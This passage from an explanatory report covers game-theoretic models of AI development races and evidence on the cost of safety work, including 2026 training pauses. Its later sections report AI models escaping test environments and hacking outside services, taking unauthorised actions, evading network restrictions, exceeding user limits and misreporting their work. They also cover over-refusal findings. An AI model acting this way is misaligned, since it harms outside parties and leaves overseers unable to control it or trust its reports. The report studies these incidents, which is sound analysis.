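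(xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σxⱼ²) / (r/R + Σxⱼ),

where the sums run over all the firms, including i. If every firm makes its best choice, they all choose the same share x, which satisfies

(3n − 1)x² − (n − 1 − 4r/R)x − r/R = 0.

Once someone builds AGI, the probability of disaster is x. The last column of the table gives each firm's average payoff at that moment, before anyone knows who will win or whether the AGI is safe.

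| Firms | Disaster, few resources (r/R = 1) | Disaster, ten times the resources (r/R = 0.1) | Average payoff per firm when AGI arrives, few resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −0.12 |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | −0.22 |

Here the critical number is three. Splitting one rich firm's resources among ten poor ones raises the risk of disaster from 14 to 29 percent.

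Extra resources make firms more careful when there are two of them and less careful when there are five. In both cases, the resources bring AGI closer whatever a single firm does, so discounting matters less. With two firms, AGI is good for them on balance, and impatience gives them a reason to hurry, which extra resources weaken. With five, AGI is bad for them on balance, and each firm has some reason to delay it, since a distant loss matters less than a near one. Extra resources weaken that reason too.

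Firms keep racing even when they expect a loss because dropping out doesn't protect them, as Dziuda argues in the University of Chicago account. With five firms and few resources, each has an expected payoff of −0.07. A firm that stopped would expect −0.14, because it would give up its chance of winning and still face the danger from the other four. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to cut safety.

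Policies that restrict computing power could backfire in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project help in some circumstances. If one firm makes a convincing promise to be more careful, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, when one laboratory shows a small amount of restraint, the others do not respond, and they would speed up if the prize were a smaller part of what laboratories stand to gain.

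In these models, competition reduces precaution because they assume that speed and safety use the same resources and that arriving first is very valuable. The result also depends on how the danger arises. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, considers players who compete by pushing a dangerous activity further, where everyone is at risk if the activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises only when there are at least two competitors, but each additional competitor makes the players less reckless. This may be because a player with more rivals has a smaller chance of the prize, and so less to gain from another step, while the disaster would be just as bad.

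### A safety threshold that rises without the firms

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, described earlier, the two firms do no safety work and face danger only while the leader's capability is above a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, and each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β.

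The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, whenever the leader is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both race forever at full speed, their profits grow at α − β and the hazard never goes away. The value of each firm, relative to its current profit, is

1/(r − (α − β) + λ),

where r is the discount rate. If both instead keep pace with the threshold at speed g, profits grow more slowly but there is no danger, and each firm is worth

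1/(r − g(α − β)).

If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), each firm gains by racing, whatever the other does, so no agreement to keep pace will last.

Now suppose λ is higher, but one firm expects its rival to race regardless. If it keeps to the threshold while it is ahead, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids a hazard of λ for as long as it can hold back the frontier. So it keeps racing if λ is below (1 − g)α. Above that point, it would rather slow down, even against a rival that never does. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which are values from one of the paper's examples, the two limits are 0.5 and 1:

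| Hazard above the threshold (λ) | Value if both race | Value if both keep pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.40 | racing |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | racing or keeping pace |
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 | keeping pace |

In the top row, both firms earn more by racing together than by keeping pace, so they would race even if they could sign a binding contract not to. Only the public would have reason to object, because its losses don't enter the firms' profits. In the middle row, racing hurts both firms, but they may still race if each expects the other to. At a hazard of 1.25, the danger is so great that racing is no longer a stable outcome.

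Greater danger and faster progress in safety therefore both make restraint easier. If g rose to 0.8, the limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and keeping pace could last even at a hazard of 0.25. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patience helps when the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the high risks later in the race.

But restraint has to begin early enough. If one firm is slightly ahead, it can slow down until its rival catches up, and then both can follow the threshold. If the leader is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime, so it keeps racing.

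Firms must also be able to observe each other's progress. In one version of the game, a new system stays secret until its developer deploys it after a fixed delay, L. A firm that breaks the agreement can race for that long before its rival notices, and it keeps the resulting lead. With λ = 0.75 and the other values above, the equations imply that an agreement holds only if L is less than about 0.27 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay. Where the hazard is high enough to rule out racing, firms can keep pace however long the delay.

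These results assume that the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need frontier systems to study, a pause would also slow that rise, and racing would look better than it does here. If the firms pay for the safety research themselves, competition could reduce it, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

### Deploying before a rival does

A much bleaker conclusion comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper from December 2025 that also treats safety as something developers learn by waiting. If an AGI's developers have done safety research for τ years, the chance that it is safe is

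π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is now the rate of learning and not a hazard. If λ is 0.2 a year, the chance is 63 percent after five years and 86 percent after ten. As in the race between states that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled, waiting reduces the danger but gives a rival time to act.

Two players each decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I, and a disaster costs each player D, whoever causes it. If the first to deploy takes the whole market, its expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other player gets −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from a disaster, so deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

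Deployment makes sense on its own terms, with a positive expected payoff, only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Between these two values lies what the paper calls the "suicide region", where players deploy an AGI that they expect to make them worse off. If I = 1, some examples are:

| Years of safety research | Chance AGI is safe | Players deploy if V is above | Worth deploying if V is above, D = 20 | Worth deploying if V is above, D = 100 |
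|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 1.6 | 13 | 60 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.2 | 4.3 | 17 |

A worse disaster widens the region, because it raises the value an AGI must have to be worth the risk but doesn't change the value at which the players deploy. Safety research narrows the region. It also lowers the value at which the players deploy, because deploying is more likely to yield the prize.

The cancellation depends on what each player thinks will happen if it holds back. Suppose V is 5 and D is 20 after five years of research. A player that deploys has an expected payoff of −5.2, and one whose rival deploys has an expected payoff of −7.4. If both wait another five years before one deploys, and each is equally likely to be first, each has an expected payoff of about −1. If nobody ever deploys, both get 0. Deploying now is therefore the best choice only for a player convinced that its rival is about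 to deploy.

The paper assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". It leaves the value of waiting to later research, so the players never weigh what they could learn in another year against the risk that the rival moves first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch and respond to each other, and a larger danger gives them a reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the assumption that a rival state will race regardless. They argue that nobody can be certain a rival will race and that a state's own behaviour affects what its rivals do, but they are unsure what a state should do if it were certain.

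The size of the disaster, D, also no longer cancels out if players think their systems differ in safety. A player that believes its own AGI has a 70 percent chance of being safe and its rival's a 60 percent chance gains an extra 0.1 × D by deploying first, which is 2 if D is 20. The paper calls this gain the "saviour premium". The more such a player fears a disaster, the sooner it wants to deploy. By the same formula, a player that trusts its rival's precautions more than its own has a reason to hold back, which gets stronger as D grows.

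*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes removing the suicide region by making the deployer liable for the damage or by sharing the prize, as in the windfall clauses discussed earlier. Its equations imply that, after five years of research with D = 20, the losing player would have to receive about 47 percent of the AGI's value. As D grows, the required share approaches half.

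## Evidence on whether safety costs performance

Each of these models relies on an assumption about how much safety work slows development. Even in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with volunteers, the researchers decided how much faster unsafe work would be. Evidence about the actual slowdown has to come from AI companies and from experiments on AI systems.

Precautions can make a finished system less capable, as in the 2013 formula. They can use compute and staff that would otherwise go into building a stronger system, as in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. They can also delay training or release. These effects don't always occur together. A few minutes of extra training can weaken a model, while a security upgrade can delay one for weeks without making it less capable.

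### What safety training does to a finished model

Near the end of training, after a language model has learned most of its abilities, developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers measure the safety tax by testing the same model before and after this step. For reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as any fall in reasoning performance.

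Jensen and colleagues' evidence for their safety formula came from experiments in 2021 and 2022, in which scores on some safety benchmarks rose with compute according to a power law. The 2022 work suggested that, as models grow, their helpfulness and harmlessness improve in much the same way. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the 2021 work with the first study of the safety tax, the possibility that safety training makes a model less capable.

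Reasoning models arrived later, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and training a model to reason undid some of its earlier safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss and then tried to reverse it. They used Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model, and s1.1-32B, a version of it that other researchers had trained to reason. They gave the reasoning model five passes over 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, which pairs every harmful question with the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal, or SafeChain, whose examples contain long chains of reasoning.

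They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24), science questions at PhD level (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked 1,000 harmful questions and used another model to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test and the percentage of harmful answers:

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
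|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the AI model much more capable and more than three times as likely to give a harmful answer. This would correspond to a positive θ in the compute-pricing model, though the share of harmful answers is not the probability of a disaster.

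DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then did worse than the original chat model on every test. A thousand examples of brief, identical reasoning may have taught it to stop thinking problems through. SafeChain lowered the average score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chat model. The 7-point drop is also uncertain, because nearly half of it comes from a fall from 12 correct answers to 9 on AIME24, which has only 30 questions.

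Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two more reasoning models built from the same chat model. SafeChain lowered one model's GPQA score by 1 point, or two questions out of 198, and cut its harmful answers from 51 to 42 percent. They suspect the loss was small because a closely related model had written the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled the model's own reasoning. The other model lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

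That last result shows why the performance loss measured in an experiment can differ from the tradeoff in a race model. The curve in Modeling Cooperation's web app describes the best tradeoff developers could achieve, while an experiment shows only what one method achieved. A method that makes a model weaker and no safer is far below the curve.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. The SafeChain researchers had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, defining the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" bring. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

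### Attempts to remove the tax

Several methods try to keep safety training from damaging other abilities. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the damage as a kind of forgetting. Its method estimates how each training step would affect the model's general performance and removes the part of the step that would reduce it.

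*ThinkSafe* (2026) has a model write its own safety examples, which avoids training it on another model's style of reasoning. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, this produced better safety than two competing methods and about the same reasoning ability. Because the comparison is with other safety training methods, it doesn't show that safety training no longer reduces performance. The 2025 survey describes earlier fixes, such as merging models, that reduced the losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering but left a slight drawback.

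Developers can also intervene earlier, in the data from which a model first learns. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to this data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to implement and reduces capability only slightly. If that is right, the models that companies sell will tend to show little loss of capability from safety measures, whatever the real tradeoff is, because developers will have left out the most burdensome precautions.

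### Refusals and worse answers

A model can become less useful without losing any knowledge if it refuses reasonable requests. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge and found that alignment training made them refuse more sensitive questions. The average accuracy score for the questions they still answered was 0.48 for models without alignment training and 0.66 for fully trained ones. Part of this rise could occur without any improvement in knowledge, because a model that refuses questions it would have got wrong scores higher on the rest.

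Among 17 models of known size, the correlation between size and the performance lost to safety was weak (0.17) and not statistically significant. The way developers trained a model seemed to matter more. Developers therefore can't count on scale alone to eliminate this loss.

Counting refusals can also miss some of the usefulness lost to safety alignment. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety alignment in several languages, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. Refusals explain most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On two other sets, much of the loss comes from answers that are worse in ways that appear only when someone compares the two models' answers side by side.

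These studies mostly test what a model will say. But companies increasingly sell agents, which carry out tasks using software and the internet and can be dangerous without ever answering a harmful question. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) distinguishes an agent's competence, its restraint (whether it stays within the authority the user gave it) and its resistance to attackers. Tests that record only whether a model refuses or complies don't measure restraint. The paper also points to a case in which a model became less safe after it was trained to resist attacks.

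### Compute and staff

Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on eight high-end chips to train with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain, too little time to decide a race. The heavier demands in 2026 came from securing the most capable models and the systems companies train them on.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then raised the security standards for its research. It said this had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

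Anthropic has moved people as well as money. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November 2026 the company had transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. This closely matches Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' assumption that speed and safety draw on the same resources.

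Some of Anthropic's safety work also protects its competitive position. The company fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters to make it harder to steal model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without paying to train it, so even a company that cared only about winning would pay for some of this security. Anthropic's AI, Claude, is helping write software to replace outside components that might be insecure, so a more capable AI is making some of the safety work cheaper.

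Safety may also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He claims that once a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If so, some precautions attract some of the talent they require, and rivals have a reason to copy them. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

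### Training on hold

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, including some for the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. Smaller runs then continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

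OpenAI was also concerned that Astra itself might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required. OpenAI began releasing the model in early September.

Anthropic paused some training for a similar reason. After its models took unauthorised actions in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, it stopped using the higher-risk environments in which models practise tasks. The pause lasted several weeks. The Russian-language report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) describes a new safeguard that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. By August 31, most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed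 manual review or an updated safeguard.

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost research time by pausing, but they also needed safety to keep operating. A company whose models break into other firms' systems during training can expect lawsuits, angry customers and government intervention. If outsiders would have forced either company to stop anyway, pausing voluntarily set it back less than the lost weeks suggest. A race model that leaves out regulators and customers would count all of those weeks as a sacrifice for safety.

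### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done.

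Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles may also teach it to get past its user's restrictions. This is the closest parallel in 2026 to the tradeoff in the 2013 model, since more persistent agents seem to have been less restrained.

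Customers want both persistence and restraint. OpenAI had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to do harder tasks with less human help. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work isn't much use for that, so the product needed restraint to work. OpenAI gave up a release, but it also avoided selling a product that many buyers would have found unreliable. It may mainly have lost time, because it is still refining the underlying model.

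Concern for customers does less to prevent rare failures that users wouldn't notice, and it applies mainly to models that a company sells. Jain said that OpenAI's standards are especially high for models it releases to users, but in September an internal research model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI responded by stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further safeguards.

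### A delay without an incident

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's reason, that "unilateral commitments" made no sense while "competitors are blazing ahead". In November, the company nevertheless delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

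Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

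Since no incident forced Anthropic to stop, this pause is better evidence than the summer ones of a company accepting a sacrifice. Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave up much. In the LessWrong discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished training a set of models and would have moved on to refining them anyway. Another counted the transferred staff as a further sacrifice, but noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic's position relative to its closest rival would barely have changed.

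The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but they had been trading for less than two weeks, and a share price can move for many reasons on a single day.

### From precautions to the chance of catastrophe

All this evidence concerns what developers give up for safety. No model in this literature uses a data-based estimate of how much a given amount of precaution lowers the chance of catastrophe. Jensen and colleagues based the shape of their safety formula on benchmark scores, but they treat the formula's output as the probability of avoiding disaster, and no experiment has linked benchmark scores to that probability.

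The harmful scores in the study by Huang and colleagues don't measure the probability of disaster. One question counted as harmful is a request for a Spanish swear word. A model that refuses such questions might still help cause a catastrophe, and one that answers them might be too weak to do much damage.

Better tests can still give conflicting results. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings may be true, since they come from different tests, and nobody knows which kind of test better predicts the chance of a catastrophe.

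Nobody can tell what the pauses prevented either, because that would require observing the same company training the same models without stopping. Comparing companies or years wouldn't solve this, because developers spend more on safety as their systems become more dangerous, and better monitoring uncovers incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed. A simple comparison could therefore make safety work look harmful even if it reduces the danger.

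Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. This implies that precaution is highly effective, which is a claim about the missing relationship between safety effort and the probability of disaster. The claim rests on his judgement of how safeguards, careful training and the willingness to hold a model back would work.

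Incidents provide some measurements of individual safeguards. When OpenAI's research model reached the chatbot in September, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from those times would require knowing what a more capable model could do in two and a half hours, and whether it would trigger an alert at all.
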